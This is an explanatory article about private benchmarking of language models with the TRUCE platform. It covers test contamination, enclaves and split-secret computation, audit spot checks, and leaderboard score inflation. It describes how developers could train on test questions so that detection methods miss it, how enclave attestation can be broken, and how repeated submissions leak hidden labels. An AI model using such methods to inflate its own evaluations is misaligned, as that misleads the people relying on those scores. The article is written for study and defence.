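# TRUCE and private benchmarking: testing language models on hidden test sets

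## Why keep a test set hidden from the company whose model takes it?

Private benchmarking means testing an AI model on questions that the model's owner never sees. Researchers have proposed it for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because many published tests have ended up in the text these models learn from. In 2024, a team at Microsoft Research India presented TRUCE (TRusted UnContaminated Evaluation), an open-source platform for private benchmarking.

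A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. The evaluator puts each question to the model, compares the answer with the recorded correct one, and reports the share that match. Every model gets the same questions, so the scores are a quick and cheap way to compare rival models or two versions of one model. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) point out in *TRUCE* that companies rely on these scores when deciding which version to release.

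Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Training adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so that it predicts its training text better. If that text includes a test question with its answer, the model becomes more likely to give that answer when it is asked the question again. This raises its score, though it may be no better at problems of that kind. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares this to two students who both get 92% in an exam, where one had the answer key beforehand and nobody can tell which from the marks alone.

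### How test questions get into training data

Test questions get into training data most simply through public files. Developers collect training text by crawling the web, and their crawlers can pick up a benchmark posted online. Taking the original file down later does little good, since people copy public test sets into code repositories, forums and derived datasets within months of release, according to Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets should be Contamination-Resistant*. Developers who try to keep tests out can still miss some. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. They found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set, word for word, in one of its training datasets. ZebraLogic is a collection of logic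 puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since fixed the error.

Translated and reworded copies of a test are harder to keep out of training data. The usual filter looks for strings of words that a training document shares with a known test, and a translation shares none. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, showed that training on translated test sets raised scores on the originals and evaded the detection methods of the time. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, later measured the gain from different amounts of translated test data. They trained four small open models further on Arabic versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, then tested them in English. All four improved, but a Mistral model rose from 57.7% to 69.0% and a Qwen model only from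 55.3% to 58.1%.

Reworded equivalents of test items are also common in ordinary training text. Spiesberger and colleagues counted a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. By that standard, Olmo 3's training data contained duplicates of 76% of the problems in a CodeForces competitive programming test set and of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. These duplicates aren't necessarily leaks. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers write all the time, so matching code could have been written independently of the benchmark. A dataset owner, the party that holds a test set, can stop people from rewording the test by hiding it, but can't do anything about similar problems already in circulation.

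Testing can also leak questions, because an evaluator who types them into a company's chatbot gives them to the company. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) surveyed research on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from the first year after ChatGPT's release. Of 212 relevant papers, 90 (42%) had used ChatGPT's web interface, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on what users entered. The survey did not count queries through the programming interface (API), because OpenAI's terms excluded those from training. The 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. Some of the papers also supplied the correct answers, but even questions without answers can help a model, because they come with instructions for the task.

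The 4.7 million figure is an estimate of exposure. It assumes that researchers entered the whole dataset unless their paper mentioned sampling. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of this data the company trained on. The survey also describes how researchers used the models in 2023, and use of the web interface fell quickly after OpenAI opened its API in March of that year.

A more recent case is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors type in a prompt and vote between two anonymous answers. Companies whose models appear often collect many of these prompts. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena data. They also ran an experiment in which they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of similar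 prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the experiment does show how much a company could gain by training on this data.

All these leaks begin when someone other than the test's owner gets the questions, and hiding the test prevents that. Angulo and colleagues call them all direct contamination and argue that a hidden test set prevents no other kind. A model may still have trained on the published case reports used to write the questions, or on so many problems from the same template that it can answer without the reasoning being tested. Its training data may also include the outcome of an event that the test asks it to predict. A model that can search the web may find the answers during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that leaked answers inflated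 such models' scores on public medical benchmarks by up to 4%. Keeping a test off the web helps prevent such lookups, as long as no copy leaks.

### What a leaked test does to the score

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's score changes with the number of copies of the test set in its training text. They used the test set of MATH, which holds 5,000 competition problems, and trained language models from scratch at five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (individual weights). At each size, they trained a separate model for each number of copies, from zero to 3,162. Models trained on up to 10 copies scored about as badly as those trained on none, but at around 100 copies the scores jumped to the maximum.

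The models had memorised the solutions. When the researchers changed only the wording or only the numbers in the problems, scores fell to near zero, the same as those of uncontaminated models. Choosing each next word more randomly also lowered the contaminated models' scores most. A setting that roughly halved scores at low doses of contamination cut them by a factor of up to 40 at high doses.

Accuracy was not the only measure. The team also tracked the loss, which records how poorly a model predicts the reference solutions, and fitted it with the formula

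L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

Here C is the computing power spent on training, R is the number of copies, and C₀ and α are constants fitted for each value of R. E(R) is the floor that the loss approaches as computing power grows without limit. With no copies the floor was 3.594, and with 316 copies it was 0.0347. A single copy brought almost all the models below 3.594. If the formula holds at every scale, one leaked copy lowers the loss further than any amount of extra computing on clean text could, but that assumption is very uncertain because the curve was fitted to such small models.

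The MATH test set contains about 1.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), so 100 copies make 140 million. That is about a fifth of the smallest model's training text and 2% of the largest model's. Leading models train on trillions of tokens, so 100 copies would be a far smaller share of their training text. Schaeffer and colleagues found that adding fresh text diluted the effect.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested amounts of duplication closer to those in real training data, and their results were less reassuring. They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training items duplicate a benchmark item in substance. They then trained already capable models further on data that included reworded items from the reasoning benchmark MuSR at that rate. Scores rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on MuSR questions whose duplicates the models had not seen, but related benchmarks mostly showed no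 such gain. The training items came with worked reasoning from a stronger model, which may account for part of the improvement, and the effect differed between benchmarks. Even so, the two experiments together suggest that small models trained from scratch memorise particular solutions, while larger ones can also learn to do better on a particular test's unseen questions.

Outsiders can't correct a contaminated score by subtracting a fixed amount. The inflation depends on the model, the benchmark, how much the model was exposed to the test data and at what stage of training, and outsiders usually know only the benchmark.

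OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly for this reason, and urged other developers to do the same. The benchmark consists of 500 programming tasks drawn from real bug reports in open-source projects, and most developers of leading models had quoted their scores on it. OpenAI's announcement, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), describes using GPT-5 to question three other models about the tasks over up to 15 turns each. All three (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem text verbatim. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identifier.

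The benchmark had flawed tasks as well as contamination. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. These flaws increased the advantage from contamination, because a model that remembered the original fix could satisfy a requirement that the task description never mentioned. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken. Contamination was not a reason for the withdrawal. A test set needs to be sound as well as hidden, but hiding it makes its flaws harder for outsiders to find.

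### Why not catch contamination afterwards?

If evaluators could reliably detect contamination, they could publish their tests and discard the affected scores. The direct method is to search the training data, but most developers do not release it. Evaluators therefore examine the model's behaviour, for example by asking it to complete a test question from its first half or checking whether it assigns suspiciously high probabilities to the exact wording. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) applied a similar test to seven models and seven benchmarks and found signs that almost all the models were contaminated with almost all the benchmarks.

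These detection methods assume that a model treats text it has seen differently from text it has not. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024), a review of 50 papers, showed that some of the assumptions behind them fail in practice. Several methods also fail when the test questions are translated. In the Arabic experiment, a detector based on word probabilities did no better than chance at identifying the MMLU questions the models had been exposed to. Reworded duplicates are hard to filter out even with access to the training data. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filtering methods on the ones they had found, no single method removed more than about 6.5%.

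Models that write out their reasoning before answering are even harder to check for contamination. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model on benchmark questions with worked solutions, then tried ten detection methods on it. Several worked at first. A short round of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and is rewarded for good answers, then weakened most of them, yet the model still scored about five points higher than one that had never seen the questions. When the contamination came as the last step of training, almost every method performed close to random guessing. A developer could therefore cheat with little risk of being caught, and an honest developer could not prove that it hadn't cheated. Angulo and colleagues conclude that the truthful entry under contamination for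 a closed model is often "unknown".

Rajore and colleagues draw the practical conclusion that evaluators should prevent contamination, since they cannot count on finding it.

The established ways of keeping test questions out of training data all have gaps. A canary string is a unique code that authors place in benchmark files so that developers can filter out any document containing it. It works only if copies keep the code and developers act on it. The online post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both recite one, and that Google does not filter by canary strings. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google filters for the benchmark questions themselves, which the commenter considers the stronger method. Password protection stops automatic crawlers, but it doesn't stop a person who has the password or protect copies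 posted elsewhere. Regularly replacing the questions helps for a while, but the new ones soon end up in training data too, and scores from different years aren't comparable because they come from different tests.

### Open and closed models

Keeping the test set private is enough for some models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so a dataset owner can download the model, test it on their own machine and announce the result without sharing the questions. Everyone else has to trust the dataset owner to run the test properly, but the developer learns nothing it could use in the next round of training.

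Many of the most capable models are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights on their own servers and answer queries through an API. Testing such a model requires sending every question to its owner, who has the most to gain from a high score. The dataset owner cannot take the questions back afterwards, or check whether the model owner has kept a promise not to train on them. Even a company that intends to keep that promise may train on the questions by accident, because evaluators wrap them in instructions and sometimes alter them, which makes them hard to recognise and remove from millions of user conversations.

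Moving the model to the dataset owner's machine puts the model at risk instead of the questions. Anyone who holds the weights can run a copy, so a developer that has spent heavily on training has little reason to give them to an outside tester. The dataset owner may also have reasons for secrecy other than wanting a clean score. Companies build internal benchmarks from their customers' data, which they may have no right to share, and AI developers regard their own test sets as a competitive advantage. Under ordinary arrangements, either the developer gets the questions or the evaluator gets the weights. TRUCE offers several ways to run the test, and the strongest don't require either side to reveal its secret to the other.

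## How does TRUCE score a model without revealing the questions or the model?

In March 2024, Microsoft Research India published *Private Benchmarking to Prevent Contamination and Improve Comparative Evaluation of LLMs* (Chandran, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024), which described five ways to run a private test and whom each requires the parties to trust. The revised version by Rajore and colleagues, published in June, added the TRUCE platform and timings for the main methods. In November 2025, GitHub still listed the platform's last update as 1 July 2024, so TRUCE is best thought of as a research prototype.

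The score is usually accuracy, the share of answers that match the recorded ones (the labels). For a test of t items,

Accuracy = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_t) / t

where z_i is 1 if M(w, x_i) = l_i, and 0 otherwise. Here x_i is a question and l_i its label, M is the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), and w stands for its weights. The two parties have to compute this number without showing each other their secrets: the questions and labels on one side, the weights and often the architecture on the other. They can compute other functions in the same way, including checks on the quality of the test.

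### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Who else sees the questions | Who else sees the weights | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted model owner | The model owner | Nobody | The model owner not to train on the questions |
| Trusted dataset owner | Nobody | Everybody, as the weights are public | The dataset owner to run the test properly |
| Trusted third party | The third party | The third party | The third party to keep both secrets and run the test properly |
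| Enclave | Nobody | Nobody | The chip makers, the evaluation program and whoever has physical access to the machine |
| Secure multiparty computation (EzPC) | Nobody | Nobody | Both parties to follow the protocol, and usually a dealer that supplies random numbers |

Most evaluators already use one of the first two arrangements, querying a closed model through its API or downloading an open-weight one. A trusted third party can test a closed model without showing its owner the questions, but the owner has to hand over the weights. One careless or dishonest employee of the third party could then leak both the questions and the weights.

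With either the enclave or EzPC, no outside organisation needs to see both the model and the questions. An enclave can hide both the model's weights and its architecture from the dataset owner. EzPC requires both parties to know the architecture, which is a drawback for a company that treats its model's design as a trade secret.

### Running the test in an enclave

An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), uses hardware to keep code and data encrypted in memory, out of reach of the machine's operator. It may be a small protected area of a processor or a whole virtual machine. Early enclaves covered only the central processor (CPU), but large language models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs). Nvidia extended the protection to GPUs with its Hopper chips, which include the H100 (*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, 2025).

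A private test in an enclave starts with attestation, in which the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software the enclave is running and signs it with a secret key. Each owner checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the evaluation program they agreed on. Both owners need to have inspected the program beforehand, because one that printed all the questions would get an equally valid signature. When the model runs on a GPU, the owners need evidence about that chip too. NVIDIA offers a service that checks the GPU's and CPU's reports together. The model owner can then release the key that decrypts the model.

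The owners then encrypt the model and the test set with the enclave's public key. Only the enclave can decrypt them, so the machine's operator handles only encrypted files. Inside the enclave, the program decrypts both, runs the model on each question and compares the answers with the labels. Only the score should leave the enclave. If a second model grades the answers, it has to run inside as well, because answers can reveal the questions.

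The owners still have to trust the chip makers, because the procedure depends on their hardware and signing keys. They also have to trust their own reading of the evaluation program, and make sure that the machine receiving their files is the one they checked. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports a weakness in that last step. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that an attacker can divert a connection, so that a user verifies a genuine enclave but encrypts data for a different, compromised machine. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected real services, including one that Meta built for WhatsApp.

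### Attacks on enclaves

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves on machines they could physically reach. In October 2025, a team from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed the best-known attack, TEE.fail, which works against recent Intel and AMD server processors. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as a cheap, simple attack that takes three minutes. It requires physical access and control of the operating system, and whoever runs the machine has both.

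TEE.fail also affects GPUs. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker can extract the keys that sign attestations and use them to run AI workloads without the protection of Nvidia's enclaves. In a private benchmark, a dishonest host could then pass off an ordinary machine as an enclave, and the owners would send it the model and the test questions.

The chip makers mostly answered that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and rules out a fix. Nvidia acknowledged the problem, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. AMD did issue updates in December 2025 for a different attack that needs physical access, described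 in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though it considered that attack out of scope.

Newer attacks have followed. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that a small, low-cost device can interfere with protected virtual machines on both Intel and AMD hardware, and can be used to forge attestations on Intel's version. Another attack, Fabricked, targets AMD enclaves through start-up firmware. Tom's Hardware notes that cloud providers control this firmware and that AMD's security model treats it as untrusted. Enclaves are meant to protect against such a host, so Fabricked is harder to dismiss as out of scope.

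The danger to a private benchmark depends on who hosts the machine that runs the test. A cloud company with no stake in the result has little reason to tamper with its servers and would risk its reputation by doing so. A model owner that hosts the test has both the access and the motive to tamper. But the cloud services that Chandran and colleagues suggest belong to Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which all develop their own models. If a Google model were tested on Google's cloud, the company with the most to gain from seeing the questions would control the hardware.

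Commercial services that run models in enclaves have so far had trouble with more ordinary weaknesses. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes breaches at two providers, Phala and NEAR AI. The affected Phala server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave. At NEAR AI, an attacker exploited software flaws to run malicious code in November 2026. Miller found that the software behind these services had received only one professional audit. A benchmark run should be easier to secure than a public service because it can use a short program that accepts no outside requests and shuts down afterwards, though someone competent still has to check that program.

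### Computing with split secrets

EzPC, a system from Microsoft Research, uses secure multiparty computation instead of protected hardware. This cryptographic method lets parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The basic technique is secret sharing, which splits a number into two parts that each look random.

Suppose all calculations keep only the last two digits. The number 35 could be split into 72 and 63, because 72 + 63 = 135, which ends in 35. A party that holds only the 72 learns nothing about the original number, since the other part could be anything from 0 to 99. To add two shared numbers, each party adds the parts it holds. If the second number is 12, split into 40 and 72, one party gets 72 + 40 = 112, which becomes 12, and the other gets 63 + 72 = 135, which becomes 35. Adding the two parties' results gives 47, the sum of the original numbers.

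Multiplication is harder, and here a dealer can help by handing out random numbers in advance. Imagine a toy model with a single weight, 7, and a question encoded as the number 5. The dealer gives the model owner a random mask of 23 and the dataset owner a random mask of 81. It also multiplies the masks (23 × 81 = 1,863, which becomes 63) and splits the result into 50 for the model owner and 13 for the dataset owner. The calculation then runs as follows:

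1. The model owner adds its mask to the weight and sends 7 + 23 = 30.
2. The dataset owner adds its mask to the question and sends 5 + 81 = 86.
3. The model owner computes 50 − 23 × 86 = −1,928, which becomes 72 after adding 2,000.
4. The dataset owner computes 13 + 30 × 5 = 163, which becomes 63.

Keeping only the last two digits, the parts 72 and 63 again add up to 35, which is 7 × 5. The product 30 × 5 is too large by 23 × 5. Subtracting 23 × 86 removes that excess but also takes away 23 × 81, which adding the dealer's 50 and 13 restores. The model owner has seen only the masked question, 86, and the dataset owner only the masked weight, 30. They keep the product split and carry their parts into the next step, because if the dataset owner saw the 35, it could divide by 5 and recover the weight.

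A language model also contains steps that are not simple sums and products, such as comparing two numbers. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) is the part of EzPC that handles these steps efficiently for GPT-style models on GPUs. It splits the function as well as the numbers. For each step, the dealer makes two keys, one per party, and neither key reveals the function on its own. The parties apply their keys to the same masked number and get two parts that add up to the masked result.

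The dealer makes these keys without seeing the weights or the questions. But it knows the masks, so a dealer that colluded with the model owner could subtract 81 from 86 and reveal the question. Chandran and colleagues describe EzPC as letting parties compute "without trusting any entity or each other", and neither they nor Rajore and colleagues mention a dealer, but Sigma uses a trusted dealer. The two parties could generate the random numbers together with other cryptographic protocols, but Gupta and colleagues did not build or time that version.

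Sigma's security proof also assumes that both parties follow the protocol, even if they study every message for clues. The proof doesn't cover a party that sends false messages, which matters when a company has a commercial interest in its score. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) presented Mosformer, a stronger protocol that withstands parties that break the rules. They report speeds comparable to those of several systems without this protection, excluding preparatory work. Their tests used BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny by today's standards.

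### What the protection costs

Rajore and colleagues timed the methods on Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. One sample took 0.05298 seconds without protection, 0.05354 seconds in an enclave (about 1% longer), and 12.269 seconds with EzPC (about 230 times as long). A test of 5,153 samples would take under five minutes without protection or in an enclave, and about 17.6 hours with EzPC. EzPC would also require the two parties to exchange about 199,000 GB of data, or 39 GB per sample.

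The EzPC figures in *TRUCE* probably leave out the dealer's work, because 39 GB per sample is too little to include keys on the scale that Gupta and colleagues reported. In their tests of Llama2-7B, each 128-token input needed 255 GB of keys. The dealer took 20 seconds to generate them and 217 seconds to send them over a fast local network, while the calculation itself took 23 seconds.

Each key works only once, so every sample needs a new set. At the rate Gupta and colleagues measured, the keys for 5,153 samples would total about 1.3 million GB and take 13 days to send. The dealer can send them in advance because they don't depend on the questions or the weights, but both parties need somewhere to store them.

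Gupta and colleagues also simulated a slower connection, closer to what two organisations in different cities might have. The calculation for one input then took 5.7 minutes instead of 23 seconds. At that rate, the 5,153-sample test would take about 20 days, even with all the keys already in place.

EzPC gives almost the same score as an ordinary test. It replaces the usual arithmetic with whole numbers of limited precision, which could change some answers. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the next word, Llama2-7B scored 69.92% with Sigma and 70.17% without it, a difference of about 13 of the 5,153 questions.

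Rajore and colleagues call the enclave's overhead "negligible" and EzPC's "tractable". Both judgements rest on averages over ten samples of 100 tokens each, which are weak evidence about models that write long answers. A model reads the whole prompt, then writes its answer one token at a time, and each token needs a new round of calculation. If EzPC took 1.2 seconds per new token, a tenth of the 12 seconds it took per sample, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 20 minutes. Models that reason before answering often write far more than that.

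Larger models need more time and larger keys. Sigma took 38 seconds per input on Llama2-13B, which has 13 billion parameters, and needed 419 GB of keys. Newer methods have reduced this overhead only a little. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) is 1.24 to 1.50 times faster than Sigma on BERT and GPT-style models, with keys 20–24% smaller. Even if the best of these speed-ups carried over to Llama2-7B, EzPC would still be about 150 times slower than an unprotected run. *FuseFSS* also still assumes a dealer and parties that follow the protocol. For now, EzPC suits small models and tests with short answers, such as multiple-choice questions.

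Enclaves work much better for large models. NVIDIA now supports protected operation across eight H100 GPUs. Their combined 640 GB of memory can hold about 300 billion weights at two bytes each, though running a model also takes some of that memory for other data. Intel (2026) offers a way to check the CPU and several GPUs in a single attestation. The attestation usually happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't slow down each question.

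Commercial use shows that enclaves are fast enough for benchmarks of ordinary size. Phala runs models only in enclaves, and Miller reports that it processed about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day for a single reseller in the month before the November breach. These figures don't measure the overhead for a leading model writing long answers, which may differ from the 1% that Rajore and colleagues measured on short samples. Outside evaluators chose enclaves for the 2026 pilot on a Google model.

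## How can outsiders trust a score from a test they cannot read?

A private test run in an enclave or with EzPC gives the public a single number. Anyone can check a published benchmark for wrong answers or rerun it. With a hidden test, outsiders need other evidence that the questions are sound and that the model on sale is the one that was tested. They also need to know how many attempts the company made and whether the test's owner had a reason to favour the company.

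### Is the test any good?

An auditor can write a quality check as a program and run it under the same protection as the test, so that only the verdict comes out. Rajore and colleagues suggest this for any check a program can perform. Such a program could catch duplicate questions or missing labels, but it usually takes a person to notice that a question is ambiguous or its label is wrong, so they propose a spot check for those problems.

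The auditor picks k items at random, the dataset owner hands them over with their labels, and the auditor inspects each one. Suppose the share of good items in the whole test is below some level a. Each random item then has a probability below a of being good, so the probability that all k pass is below about a^k. For a target of 95% good items and a sample of 100,

0.95^100 ≈ 0.006

If more than 5% of the items are bad, the auditor will miss this at most about 6 times in 1,000. To be equally sure that at least 99% of the items are good, the auditor has to inspect about 510 of them, or roughly a tenth of a 5,000-item test. The dataset owner must then either trust the auditor to keep those items secret or stop using them.

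Spot checks are good at finding badly flawed tests. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An auditor who can recognise a broken task would find one in a random sample of 15 from a test that flawed more than 99% of the time. But the check is too strict for tests that are merely good. A test with 97% good items exceeds the 95% target, yet it would fail a check of 100 items about 95% of the time, because a single bad item is enough to fail it. Inspecting items one by one also can't show whether the questions together measure the intended skill.

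The calculation assumes that the dataset owner is honest. A dishonest owner could wait to hear which items the auditor wants, then write good ones. A commitment prevents this by fixing a value that the owner can reveal later but not change. One common method is to publish a hash, a short string computed from the item and a long random number. The hash doesn't reveal the question, and the random number stops people from testing guesses at it. When the auditor asks for item 37, the owner reveals the item and its random number, and the auditor recomputes the hash to check that it matches the published one.

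The test owner could still show the auditor a good test and run a poor one on the model. To prevent this switch, Rajore and colleagues propose that the test owner give the auditor and the model owner the same commitment, then show that the model took the committed test. With EzPC, this requires a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. With an enclave, the test owner sends in the test and the random numbers, and the evaluation program checks the fingerprints before the test begins. This is much simpler, since computing a fingerprint takes very little work. Rajore and colleagues give no timings for the zero-knowledge version.

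### Is the scored model the one people use?

In April 2025, Chatbot Arena's organisers admitted that the Llama 4 Maverick model on their leaderboard was not the version that Meta had released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), they said the tested model had been customised "to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. The leaderboard's current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, require a company that previews a model to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the organisers find a difference, they remove the score until they can test the public version. Outsiders still depend on the company's word and on somebody noticing any difference. A company could also switch models later to save money, a risk that Qu, Sun and colleagues raise about commercial services in general in *zkGPT*.

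*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to link a score to the model that answers the customer. As in TRUCE, an enclave runs the test on encrypted files from both sides. It computes hashes of the model, the test questions and the scoring program, then publishes the result in a public log with an attestation that links the result to those hashes. When a customer uses the model, a second enclave loads it, computes its hash and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the log. Each answer comes with a signed record that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit score. Because the log also identifies the test, an auditor who has inspected the questions can check that the model was tested on the same ones.

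The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and ran Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclaves had no GPU and little memory, so they compressed the model to four bits per weight, while the GPU comparison used 16 bits.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four CPU cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
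| No enclave, four CPU cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, eight CPU cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

By these figures, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the difference at 21.7 times, but that figure matches the four ordinary CPU cores, not the enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from running without a GPU, since the enclave itself only roughly doubles the price. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with a protected GPU to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. Rajore and colleagues measured a 1% slowdown on such a GPU, which suggests the overhead could be far lower.

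The protocol lets a company have a compressed copy of its model audited and serve the full model to customers, with an attestation that the copy came from the full model. The score is then only an estimate for the full model. In the prototype, the full-precision model scored 7.5 percentage points higher on MMLU than the compressed one in the enclave, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could handle at once. A company that wants a score for the exact model it sells has to have that version audited.

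Customers also have to trust the enclave's maker, in this case Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a score harder to fake, but it puts the model and the questions at greater risk, because a single broken enclave can leak both. The link also works only for customers whose requests go to an enclave, because those who use an ordinary API can't check which model is answering.

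Zero-knowledge proofs could provide the link without trusted hardware. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a company publishes a commitment to its weights and claims that the model reaches a certain value on some evaluation text. The company then proves that the committed weights give that value, and an auditor can verify the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation. The evaluation text is public in this scheme, so a private benchmark would need a proof that also hides the questions. Speed is another obstacle. Schnabl and colleagues describe an earlier system of this kind as orders of magnitude slower than theirs, and Qu and colleagues developed *zkGPT* because existing methods were too inefficient or couldn't handle language models.

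### Do repeated scores leak the test?

Each score gives away a little information about the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how someone could exploit this in a machine learning competition, where entrants submit answers to a test whose labels they can't see. The entrant submits random guesses and keeps those that score at least half. For each question, the entrant then takes the answer that most of these guesses gave. On a test of five yes/no questions, it might go like this:

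| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden labels | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | |
| Guess A | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | 3/5 |
| Guess B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3/5 |
| Guess C | No | No | Yes | No | No | 3/5 |
| Majority answer | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | 4/5 |

An entrant who knows nothing about the subject can combine three guesses that each scored 60% into one that scores 80%, though in practice gains are slower. Blum and Hardt proved that the advantage over chance grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of questions. For a test of 5,000 yes/no questions, this comes to about 1 percentage point after 10 submissions and 10 points after 1,000. The gain does not carry over to other questions. In their experiment, 4,000 of 12,000 labels determined the public score, and the attack raised that score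 while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed near chance.

A model owner could inflate a score by submitting models that pick answers from arbitrary features of a question's wording, then building one that follows the majority vote of those that scored well. Hiding the questions as well as the labels makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. Inflation is more likely to happen by accident, when a developer tests many versions on the same benchmark and keeps every change that raises the score, including some that helped only by luck. *CapBencher* makes the same objection to private benchmarks for language models.

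The simplest defence is to limit the number of runs. TRUCE makes this possible because both owners have to agree to each evaluation, so the dataset owner can refuse further requests. Blum and Hardt's Ladder method tolerates many more runs. It shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin; otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of one point, an entrant whose best is 70% and whose next model gets 70.6% sees 70% again and can't tell whether the change helped. For k submissions and n test examples, the error in the best score shown grows at most in proportion to (log(k)/n)^(1/3), so extra submissions distort that score far less than they would if every result were shown.

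The Ladder also did little harm to honest entrants. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a competition on the website Kaggle, the ranking barely changed. The Ladder's weakness is that an entrant can open more than one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) showed that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts the entrant holds. A dataset owner therefore has to count runs per company, including any that its subsidiaries or contractors request.

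A company can also inflate its score without learning anything about the test, by trying many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Singh and colleagues found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to Llama 4's release. The best of several noisy scores is too high on average, even if all the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

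How much companies gain from this is in dispute. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent simulation results, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new visitors vote. It also pointed out, correctly, that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from this kind of noise.

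LMArena's point about new votes doesn't apply to a fixed hidden test. Rerunning the test uses the same questions, so a score that was high by luck will mostly stay high. The dataset owner would have to reserve some questions and use them only on the version the company releases. Kaggle similarly ranks entrants at the end of a competition on labels that weren't used for the public scores.

Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Arena's April 2026 rules still let companies test several versions and see the results privately, though it marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. TRUCE's design is stricter because the platform posts each result to its public leaderboard as soon as the evaluation ends, but two owners could still agree to run the test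 somewhere else first.

### Who watches the test's owner?

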